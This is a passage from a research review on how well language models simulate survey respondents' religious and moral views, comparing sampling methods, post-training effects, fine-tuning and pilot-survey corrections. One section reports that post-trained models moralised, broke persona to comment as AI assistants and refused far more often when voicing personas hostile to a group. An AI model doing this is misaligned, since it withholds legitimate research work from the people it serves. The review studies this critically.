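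### Nineteen moral questions in Singapore

Singapore's mix of religions makes it a harder test of whether a model can simulate disagreement. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey (WVS). They asked the model eight questions about immigration and all 19 about whether certain acts are justifiable, only two of which were in Chen and colleagues' WVS test. Each persona prompt listed 14 facts about a real respondent, including religion and ethnicity.

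The researchers compared two ways of asking the survey questions. In slow sampling, the model receives the persona with one question or a small group of questions, answers, and starts afresh for the next group. In fast sampling, it receives the whole questionnaire at once and answers it in a single reply. They simulated every person 30 times with each method. Fast sampling took 3 seconds per simulated respondent instead of 20 and cost half as much.

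Answers run from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

| Act | Average: real | Slow | Fast | Spread: real | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 1.96 |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.70 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
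| Sex before marriage | 3.96 | 4.63 | 4.69 | 2.99 | 1.68 | 1.51 |
| Suicide | 2.42 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.43 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Claiming benefits without entitlement | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fast sampling almost exactly matched Singaporeans' average view of euthanasia but produced only a third of the real spread. Many real Singaporeans reject euthanasia outright and others accept it, whereas most of the simulated ones were near the middle. Both methods overestimated Singaporeans' acceptance of divorce by about two points. On seven acts, including theft, bribery, terrorism and a man beating his wife, every simulated person answered "never justifiable". That is close to the real average for most of these acts, but far too strict for benefits fraud.

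Across all 27 questions, the simulations kept less than a quarter of the real spread. They did best on homosexuality, where they kept about two-thirds. Some of that simulated spread may come from exaggerated differences between religious groups. Lam and colleagues do not break down the results by religion, so their figures cannot rule this out.

Neither method was clearly better on moral questions. Fast sampling came closer to the real averages for homosexuality, abortion and euthanasia, while slow sampling came closer for suicide, divorce, casual sex and parents beating children. The simulated person's answer exactly matched the real person's 43% of the time with fast sampling and 41% with slow sampling. Acts that nearly everyone condemns probably account for many of these matches.

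Fast sampling was also somewhat better at reproducing which moral views go together, with one large exception. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between views on casual sex and views on sex before marriage was 0.40 in the real survey, 0.57 with slow sampling and 0.88 with fast sampling. When the model writes both answers in one reply, it may make the later one consistent with the earlier one.

Lam and colleagues treat simulated Singaporeans as useful for exploring ideas and testing survey wording, but not for claims about what Singaporeans believe. They did not try asking the model what percentage of people would give each answer, which might have recovered more of the disagreement.

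### What makes a family ideal

Factorial surveys are designed to find out which features of a case led to the verdict, since a single rating does not show this. Researchers write short descriptions, called vignettes, vary several details at random, and calculate how much each detail changes people's ratings.

Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, gave models such a survey on ideal families and compared the results with answers from 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. They used GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, the last in both English and Chinese, with personas based on real participants. The vignettes probably follow those in Aassve, Adserà and colleagues (2024), *Family ideals in an era of low fertility*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It described couples aged 45 and asked how far each family was "successful", from 0 to 10.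 The details that varied were:

- whether the couple were married, living together or divorced
- the number of children, their expected education and whether the parents were saving for them
- household income
- respect in the community
- communication within the family and contact with grandparents
- the division of work between the man and the woman, and conflict between their jobs and family life

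The models generally reproduced the direction and order of the effects. Their answers, like people's, favored families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But the models gave too much weight to harmony and respect, and they did not reproduce a difference between men's and women's answers.

The models' ratings also varied too little. Peng and colleagues report variances of 1.1 to 2.1 for the models and 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The human figures are close to the standard deviations in the 2024 study, so all of these numbers may be standard deviations. If they are, the gap in variance is larger than it looks.

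Getting the order right does not require much knowledge of China, because people in all eight countries in the 2024 study, including urban China and the United States, valued much the same things in a family. Peng and colleagues do not report separate weights for the two countries, so their results do not show whether the models reproduced the actual differences between them.

### The same verdict for different reasons

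Suppose two people rate divorce at 2 out of 10. One is a Catholic who believes a valid marriage lasts until death. The other is not religious and thinks divorce harms children. Their ratings would differ only if the circumstances changed.

| Couple seeking a divorce | Catholic | Non-religious person |
|---|---|---|
| Has young children | 2 | 2 |
| Has no children | 2 | 7 |
| Has young children, but the Church has ruled that the marriage was never valid | 7 | 2 |

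A model that gives both people a 2 on the general question has reproduced their verdicts. But if it attributes the Catholic's answer, like the other person's, mainly to worry about children, it will wrongly predict that she would accept a childless couple's divorce. A sample of such simulated Catholics could match the real average and spread on the general question without revealing the mistake.

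The family vignettes cannot reveal it either, if they follow the 2024 design. Every divorced couple in that study had at least one child, because the researchers did not count a childless divorced couple as a family, and none of the vignettes' details concerned religion. But the method could test religious reasons if the vignettes mentioned, for example, a religious wedding or a ruling by a religious authority.

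Dillion and colleagues tested only numerical ratings and say that their results may not extend to explanations or open-ended moral reasoning. The Singapore study also used only ratings. Haslett and colleagues came somewhat closer to studying reasons by using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how well statements about values such as care, loyalty and purity describe them. Purity includes avoiding spiritual contamination, which has an obvious religious side. But the questionnaire measures what people care about in general, not why they condemn a particular act. It was also a poor standard for China, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

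## How training changes the religious beliefs a model expresses

Models' errors about religion have two likely sources. Pretraining text contains far more by and about some religious groups than others, so a model answering as a Taoist or a Parsi may have been trained on little relevant text. Post-training could also make a model less likely to express believers' views, even if it learned them in pretraining. Correcting the first problem would take different pretraining text, while correcting the second would take different post-training examples or ratings.

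Comparing the same model before and after post-training could show whether an error comes from the pretraining text or from post-training. Suppose 70% of a country's Buddhists say in a survey that they believe in rebirth. If a pretrained model with the right persona prompt gives that answer 68% of the time and the assistant built from it does so 40% of the time, post-training caused the error. If both give it 40% of the time, the pretraining text is the more likely cause. A second experiment would keep the post-training the same and change the pretraining text. Nobody seems to have run either experiment on simulated believers' views of God or the afterlife, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the problem.

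### What the training text contains

Most developers draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. About 40% of all the documents were in English.

In many small languages, the little text available comes mostly from a few kinds of sites. The dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model may therefore learn such a language partly from Christian scripture, even if most of its speakers follow another religion. That would bias the model towards Christianity rather than unbelief. But about a third of the combinations have 100 documents or fewer, so this pattern is weak evidence about how models learn widely used languages such as Hindi or Arabic.

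Developers also filter the text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics, including religion, and looked for the mixture that best prepared small models for standard tests. For MMLU, a test of mostly academic knowledge, the best mixture contained much more science and technology, followed by history and health. A popular filter for educational pages changed the mix of topics in a similar way. Developers who choose text to raise test scores may therefore unintentionally cut the share of religious writing before post-training begins. The study did not test whether this changes the beliefs a model expresses.

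How the training text describes each group also matters. *The Pile* (2021), a paper on a large early training dataset, found that "radical" often appeared near "muslim" in the data, and "rational" near "atheist". Associations like these probably explain why GPT-3 so often continued sentences about Muslims with violence. Post-training cannot have caused this, because GPT-3 had none. Researchers also use some religions' texts more than others. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) found that thousands of papers on language technology seem to use religious texts, mostly those of Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

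### Models built in different countries

Nguyen and Ahmad found little sign on the cultural map that models trained on more Chinese or Arabic text answer more like people in China or the Arab world, as they would if the mix of text mattered most. Two small Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba were far towards the secular end, but a larger one scored −0.60, slightly on the traditional side. A common Chinese influence cannot explain this gap, because the three models share a developer and probably much of their training text.

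AceGPT, the model trained for Arabic, refused to answer the question on national pride, so it could not be placed on the map. For illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad used the midpoint of the scale as its answer. This placed the model closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

These results count against a simple link between a model's values and the country where it was developed, but they are a weak test of how the training text affects those values. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the answers may have drawn mainly on what the models learned from English text. But asking in the local language might not have changed much. When Haslett and colleagues asked American and Chinese models moral questions in Chinese, the answers moved only slightly towards Chinese opinion.

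Regional training looks more useful when the prompt includes a persona. SEA-LION v3, which was trained for Southeast Asia, matched Singaporean groups' most common answers better than the other six small open models did. Regional text may explain this, but so may regional post-training or a better underlying model.

Models from different companies can also share a bias. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with WVS answers from ten countries. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers overall, especially for Nigeria, and the bias was almost the same size in Claude and GPT-5.4. The developers of these two models probably used much of the same training text, but they may also have trained their assistants to respect personal choice. The models were more traditional than survey respondents only for Japan.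 Old stereotypes in the training text explain this more easily than post-training does, since developers have no obvious reason to make a model more traditional about Japan alone.

### The same model before and after post-training

Research on political opinion attributes more of the bias to post-training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political tests, while versions without post-training were fairly neutral.

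Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern when they compared seven small open pretrained models from the United States, France and China with the chat models built from them. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. The pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. However, only Qwen ended up strongly in favour of China, and with just seven pairs, the overall pattern could be due to chance.

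The neutrality of the pretrained models is also hard to interpret. Bladon and Bent averaged over the order of the options, which made pretrained models' answers almost even in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests. A model whose answers had nothing to do with the dispute would therefore have looked neutral. Bladon and Bent accept that the pretrained models may have biases that their test did not bring out. Post-training clearly changed Qwen's answers, but it may have exposed a preference that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

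In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how opinions change during post-training, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies. Next comes preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of replies labelled to show which one people preferred. The models took on most of their opinions during supervised fine-tuning, often very early in that stage.

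The choice of examples made a large difference. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a cautious assistant, raised the share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and replies, raised neutral replies by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Further training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected replies usually expressed similar values. A model could likewise become noncommittal about God by imitating an earlier assistant, even if its developer never decided how it should discuss religion. Bhatia and colleagues did not test where the pretrained models' opinions came from.

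Post-training pushes different models in different directions, so the claim that it makes models secular is too broad. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama and, to a lesser degree, Qwen more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. In the early American audit, OpenAI's post-trained model was much further from Protestants' views than its older model, but the same was not true of AI21's.

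### What a simulation gains and loses

A change in default answers may not matter to a researcher who uses personas. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested persona answers in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, published in *Sociological Methods & Research*. They compared versions of six open models without post-training, which they call "base" models, to versions with it, which they call "aligned". The models were Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or 2024.

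In the first test, models had to give a persona's opinion of a group. Each persona belonged to another group of the same type and liked, disliked or felt neutral about the group in question. One, for example, was an atheist who disliked Christians. The religious personas were Christian, atheist, Jewish and Muslim, and others varied by sex, race, sexuality, party or favourite colour. Given the same unfinished sentence, the base models moralised in about 1% of replies and the aligned models in about 40%. The researchers therefore told the aligned models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

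| Reply | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the persona's stated attitude | nearly 80% | about 60% |
| Says something negative about the group | about 33% | about 9% |
| Comments as an AI assistant | under 1% | almost 25% |

Since a third of the personas disliked the group in question, about a third of the replies should have been negative. The aligned models mostly failed on the personas that disliked the group, but did about as well as the base models on the friendly ones. A simulated survey of how religious groups view each other could therefore make the groups look more tolerant than they are. The base models refused 2% of the time, and the aligned models refused more often, up to ten times as much.

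The aligned models did better in some ways on the second test. Lyman and colleagues gave the models the profiles of 1,322 Americans and asked for four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Most aligned models gave four words and stopped, whereas most base models kept writing. The aligned models were also closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups. But their words were too positive and too rarely extreme, and they understated how much more negatively people described Republicans than Democrats. The researchers left out both versions of Gemma 2 9B, which could not do the task.

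Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor aligned models are better for every purpose, and they advise researchers to run a small test before choosing. For religion, the best choice may depend on the question. An aligned model is easier to use for a long questionnaire about prayer or heaven, but a base model may better reproduce hostility between religious groups. This advice is hard to follow with most leading commercial models because their developers do not offer the base versions.

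### Belief in God and claims of consciousness

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, July 2026) is the study that deals most directly with religious belief. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, three small models about two years old. They recorded each model's internal activity on examples that affirmed being conscious and on examples that denied it. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered survey questions, which strengthened its representation of itself as conscious. The prompts contained no persona, so these were default answers.

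| Question and scale | Before | After | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in God, 1 to 6 | 4.58 | 5.01 | |
| Belief in the supernatural, 0 to 3 | 1.20 | 2.11 | |
| Life after death, −1 to +1 | −0.73 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Animals have minds, 0 to 10 | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Technology has a mind, 0 to 10 | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The afterlife scores correspond to a rise in the models' "yes" answers from about 14% to 77% on a yes-or-no question, close to the 81% of Americans who say yes. The models' answers also moved closer to Americans' overall on 42 religion questions from the General Social Survey. Kim and colleagues also report that safety training lowers the spiritual belief these models express. They think that training models to deny being conscious also suppresses ordinary human beliefs about gods, spirits and animal minds. They say further research must establish whether the models'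 claims about their own consciousness cause the other changes.

This study uses "human" to mean American. Making a model express more religious belief brings it closer to Americans, most of whom believe in God and an afterlife, but could take it further from people in Japan, where fewer than half believe in God.

The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the change made the models more inclined to say yes. Before the change, they attributed almost exactly as much mind to technology as Americans did. Afterwards, they gave cars and television sets nearly the same rating as they gave humans, whose score hardly changed. Among the 13 supernatural items, belief rose most for vampires, witches and werewolves. The average answer on vampires went from 0.84 to 2.12, where 2 means that they "probably" exist, which is hardly a return to ordinary human belief. Questions on which "yes" is the less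 religious answer would help distinguish the two explanations. The survey has several, such as whether religions bring more conflict than peace and whether very religious people are often too intolerant, but the paper pools them with the other religion questions.

The average increase in expressed belief in God also did not occur in every model. Gemma 2 9B rose from 4.55 to 5.48 and Llama from 4.13 to 4.41, while Gemma 2 2B stayed at 5.00. It is also unclear which question the models were asked, because the main text describes a six-point scale of belief and the supplement prints a question with four options. The unmodified models averaged 4.58 out of 6, which looks fairly devout, but they averaged +0.03, almost neutral, on another measure of belief in God that runs from −1 to +1.

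The word "restores" in the title implies that the models held these beliefs before post-training, but Kim and colleagues did not give the pretrained models the survey. They examined the pretrained version of Llama, but only its internal representations.

The results also don't show that simulated believers would become more accurate. In Guan's experiments, persona prompts alone raised models' confidence in religious beliefs from sceptical levels to nearly human ones. A model that expresses doubt about the afterlife by default may already affirm it when answering as a Catholic. Researchers could test whether the change helps by repeating it with both devout and atheist personas. If it only makes models agree more, the simulated atheists would also start to profess belief in God.

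## Attempts to improve fidelity with human data

Researchers have tried to make simulated respondents more accurate with better prompts, further training and statistical corrections. These methods differ mainly in how much human data they need. Some need only a country's name, while others need thousands of completed questionnaires, which rarely exist for the populations where a simulation would be most useful.

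### Prompts that need no new data

The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, which tells the model which country's people to answer as. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that cultural prompting brought later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using a standard questionnaire on cultural values. Seven of the eight gave answers closer to the values of the country in the prompt. Japan and China remained difficult to match, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

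In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi et al. (2024) told models how an anthropologist would think about the question. They matched 303 Egyptians in the World Values Survey with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had four models answer 30 questions as each person. A model earned full credit for the person's exact answer and partial credit for a close one. With ordinary persona prompts, the models averaged 59 out of 100 for the Americans and 47 for the Egyptians.

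The anthropological prompt lists seven things to consider, such as the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views, the person's income and family ties, and the principle that no culture is better than another. The model must write a paragraph of reasoning based on them before it answers. The prompt raised GPT-3.5's score for the Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0, and its share of exact matches from 24.4% to 28.4%. Asking in Arabic instead of English helped about as much, though mainly on social values, politics and security, not religion. With either change, GPT-3.5 still scored far below the 66 it got for Americans in English.

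The improvement may have come from letting the model reason before answering, and have little to do with anthropology. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test a prompt that simply asked the model to think first. The new prompt did make scores more even across social classes and levels of education, mostly by raising scores for the groups the model had simulated worst.

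It could not do the same for religious minorities, because the profiles left out religion. The prompts for a Muslim and a Coptic Christian of the same age, class and region would have been identical. Only two of the 30 questions were about religion (how often people attend services, and whether religion is mainly about life after death or life in this world), and the study does not report their results separately for the new prompt.

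### Published descriptions and averages

For a small or remote society, the only available information may be a written description. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) proposes giving such descriptions to a model so that it can act as a member of that society in economic experiments. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The paper recommends using these "synthetic cultural agents" to generate hypotheses and try out experiments before fieldwork. The method could extend to religion, because anthropologists have described the gods and rituals of many peoples whom no pollster has interviewed. But descriptions of a people's beliefs usually contain little information about how many of them doubt those beliefs.

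Two of the same researchers later used numbers instead of descriptions. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) used published national scores for six traits: trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, returning favours and punishing unfairness. They kept only whether each score was above or below zero. They also used 658 invented situations, each with two responses, one showing more of a trait than the other. For example, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the more trusting responses for countries with trust scores above zero, and the less trusting ones for countries below zero. They trained a separate version of the model for each of 16 countries, then had it answer WVS questions without giving it the country's name.

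The table shows how closely the models' ranking of the 16 countries correlated with the published scores and with real WVS answers.

| Trait | With the published scores | With real WVS answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Returning favours | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Risk taking | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Altruism | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The training worked for trust in that the models applied what they had learned to new questions. It is much less clear whether they came to resemble people. With only 16 countries, the true relationship behind the 0.32 correlation could be anything from weakly negative to strongly positive. The correlation is low partly because of the published scores, which themselves correlated at only 0.39 with real WVS answers on trust. The moral questions, such as whether theft is justifiable, were grouped under punishing unfairness, where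 the training had no visible effect.

The untrained model's answer distributions were closer to the real ones when the prompt named the country than the trained models' were without a country name. About 37% of the untrained model's answers would have had to change to match the survey, compared with 49% for the trained models. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues warn that the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable.

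This method represents minorities even more crudely than a persona prompt does. Every Indian, whether Hindu, Muslim or Jain, gets the same sign on each of the six traits. Greece has the same six signs, so the Greek and Indian models were trained on identical labels. Researchers could replace the traits with published figures on religion, which exist for many countries, but the same limitation would remain unless they also had separate figures for each religious group.

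### Training on past surveys

Where large surveys exist, researchers can fine-tune a model on the answers themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, gave seven open models a country and a WVS question and trained them to output the share of people who chose each option. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

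Loss = Σ P(human) × ln [P(human) / P(model)]

The sum runs over the answer options. The loss is zero only when the model gives every option its real share, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose 70% of a country believes in hell and 30% does not. A model that assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of 0.08, while one that assigns 99% to belief and 1% to disbelief has a loss of 0.78, even though it correctly identifies the majority. This training therefore makes a model less likely to treat a country as unanimous.

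Cao and colleagues trained models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on countries and questions left out of training. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 means a perfect match. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the country in the test question with another chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
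|---|---|---|---|
| Eight new African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Eight new African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

The training clearly helped, even for African countries left out of the model's training data. But at least three-quarters of the improvement remained when the model was given the wrong country, so it mostly learned how people anywhere tend to spread their answers. For African countries on familiar questions, changing the order of the answer options reduced the score slightly more than naming the wrong country did, to 0.820. All the models, trained or not, also understated the differences between countries.

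Cao and colleagues excluded the 35 WVS questions on religious and ethical values from training, but used them to monitor it rather than as a final test. Their results therefore do not show how well the method works on belief in God or on divorce. They also trained and tested only on whole countries, which leaves out religious minorities.

### A direct test on the importance of God

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests a religious question, the ten-point World Values Survey item on the importance of God. It divides people in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education. One of the three models tested was Bielik-11B, which was built for Polish. When answering as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, whereas 37% of the real men in that group chose 10.

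The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on other WVS questions, using fewer than 1,200 examples from the five groups it had simulated worst. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and it matched all five groups more closely. The worst-matched groups, which had been older Americans, were now all older Chinese people.

The paper concludes that the training moved the error around instead of removing it. One possible reason is that Bielik simply learned to give higher answers, which suit the United States, where 39% of people choose 10, but not China, where 52% choose 1. Fine-tuning a model to represent devout believers better might likewise make it worse at representing unbelievers, and a developer would not notice without testing both groups.

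### More correct answers, less disagreement

Fine-tuning can also reduce differences of opinion if it rewards correct predictions about individuals. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B to prefer each respondent's real answer over another answer. Its accuracy on new WVS questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human spread. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time with no spread, so training for accuracy favors less varied answers.

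The models' answers lost much more of their spread for non-Western countries than for Western ones, and this gap began before the survey training. The pretrained Llama model on which Tulu is based gave answers about 20% more spread out than real ones for both groups of countries. After the first stage of post-training, the spread was 81% of the human level for Western countries and 43% for non-Western ones. After training on the survey answers, it was 76% and 33%.

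Making the model's choice of answers more random did not help. Ziaei had more success by taking 5% of the answers from a smaller model that had not been trained on survey data, which raised the spread of answers for Nigeria from 13% to 36% of the real level in one test. The smaller model was right only 39% of the time, so the added variety may have little to do with how Nigerians actually disagree.

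The question about God was among the 15 that Ziaei used for training, so it has no test result here either. On the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, the trained model reproduced 53% of the spread in human answers.

### Correcting an estimate with a pilot survey

Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects its results. Researchers ask a small random sample of real people the survey question, have the model answer as the same people, and measure how far off it is. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, describe the calculation, which in its simplest form is:

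Corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the pilot

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people in a country, and 80% of the simulated people say they believe in God. Researchers also interview 200 real people and compare their answers with the model's predictions for them.

| | Person believes | Person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts belief | 122 | 34 |
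| Model predicts unbelief | 10 | 34 |

The model classifies 156 of the 200 people (78%) as believers, but only 132 of the 200 (66%) are. It overstates belief by 12 points, so the corrected national estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. This is higher than the pilot's 66% because, judging by the model's predictions, these 200 people happen to be slightly less religious than the country as a whole.

The margin of error depends on how often the model is wrong about individuals:

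Margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of simulated answers / 10,000 + variance of the model's errors / 200)

The two variances are 0.16 and 0.206, which give a margin of 6.3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 68%, with a range of about 62% to 74%. The 200 interviews alone would have given 66% with a margin of 6.6 points, so the 10,000 simulated people added almost no precision. If the model had made only 28 mistakes instead of 44, wrongly predicting belief 26 times and unbelief twice, the correction would still be 12 points, but the margin would fall to 5.0, about the same as in a poll of 350 people.

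Krsteski and colleagues used four small models to simulate American answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, the estimates from their four ways of simulating people were off by 35% to 86% of the true value on average. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. But the corrected estimates were only as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 real people.

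Even that gain depended on letting the method set the weight of the simulated answers, which averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 out of 1, depending on the question. Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates less precise than those from the 100 interviews alone. The correction works mainly because it relies on the interviews.

### Small samples and small groups

Correcting a good simulation with pilot data can also make it worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 South Koreans judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They used 74 people as the pilot and tried to reproduce the answers of the rest. On a scale from 1 to 4, real people rated the accuracy of the false claims at 2.04 on average. Correction clearly improved the least accurate simulation, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12. But it made another simulation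 worse, moving its average from 2.02 to 2.11, because the pilot's own average was slightly too high.

Researchers can't use the same pilot answers both to train a model and to correct it. A fine-tuned model may memorise those answers and then appear to make no mistakes that need correcting. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B rated the false claims at 1.57, and the correction changed this only to 1.58. In one experiment with 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

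The best method in the South Korean study was a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the pilot data to choose among fixed options instead of writing its answer. It also reproduced fairly well how traits such as age and open-mindedness relate to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 for conservatives. The margin of error for conservatives is wide, but the model also had very few of them to learn from, since a pilot of 74 would include only about 11.

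Religious minorities face the same problem. If a group makes up 10% of a country, a pilot of 200 people includes about 20 of its members, and an estimate based on them has a margin of error of around 20 points. A pilot of the same size in India would include, on average, fewer than one Jain. Applying the national correction to everyone may also make estimates for some groups less accurate. In the American diet survey, this correction reduced the error for Black and Mexican American respondents but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Researchers who want accurate estimates for a minority need a separate pilot for it.

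A pilot survey of a few hundred people is affordable in most countries, and none of these tests suggests that religious questions would need a different method. But the pilot must use a random sample, which foreign organisations cannot collect in China. It also only brings a model's answers closer to what people tell interviewers, which may differ from what they believe.

### Keeping one person's answers together

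Correcting each percentage separately doesn't correct the links between beliefs. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, address this with two fine-tuned models. One predicts how often people choose each answer. The other is trained on complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's background and earlier answers. It then fills out the questionnaire in 16 possible ways for every simulated person. A program selects some of these completed questionnaires more often than others so that the overall percentages match the first model's predictions.

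For example, suppose the second model fills out 100 questionnaires. In 60, the person believes in both God and heaven; in 10, only in God; and in 30, in neither. The first model predicts that 60% of people believe in God and 50% in heaven. The program can match both figures by reweighting the three types to 50%, 10% and 40%. Because it never changes an answer within a questionnaire, it creates nobody who believes in heaven but not in God. If each answer were drawn independently from the first model's percentages, 20% of the simulated people would have that combination.

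Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B on the values questions of the European Social Survey and on an international survey of teachers. They compared it with fine-tuning on one question at a time. For Qwen in European countries left out of training, both methods matched the answers to single questions equally well, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014. On combinations of related answers, Huang's method reduced the divergence from 0.039 to 0.009. When both the countries and the questions were new, the divergence fell only from 0.061 to 0.045.

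Neither survey included a set of questions on God or the afterlife, and the researchers did not report results for religious groups. The main comparison also omitted the kind of ordinary statistical model that outperformed every language model in Kumagae and Kaneko's tests.

The method needs complete questionnaires, but not necessarily tens of thousands. With 1,000 European respondents for training, it still cut the divergence on combinations of answers by about half, from 0.042 to 0.022. Recruiting that many respondents is feasible for a national population but not for most small faiths. A team that can interview 1,000 people also already has a respectable survey, so the simulation would be useful mainly for questions the team did not ask. Its advantage on new questions was smaller than its advantage in new countries.

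## Simulated publics in policy decisions

Companies already sell simulated respondents to businesses, and several polling firms are developing their own. There is much less evidence that governments use them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes governments using AI to predict public reactions, such as how rural voters would respond to a climate law, but it names no government that has done so. The public bodies that have described their own work are mostly running tests. Two of these tests concern people outside the West, but neither is about religion.

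### Who is testing the method

In May 2026, the American polling company Gallup announced that it was researching simulated survey responses (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). About 1,000 members of its US panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup and Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, use each interview to build a simulated respondent that predicts how the person would answer new questions. Early results were close enough to human answers for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics the interviews had covered, but the announcement gives no figures. Gallup says it will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates. It may use them to test questionnaires or to model groups that are hard to reach.

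Ipsos is also working with a Stanford laboratory to build and test panels of "digital twins", which are simulated respondents modelled on real survey participants. YouGov (2026) promotes its own version to businesses. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated American opinion poorly in a test by Pew Research Center, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

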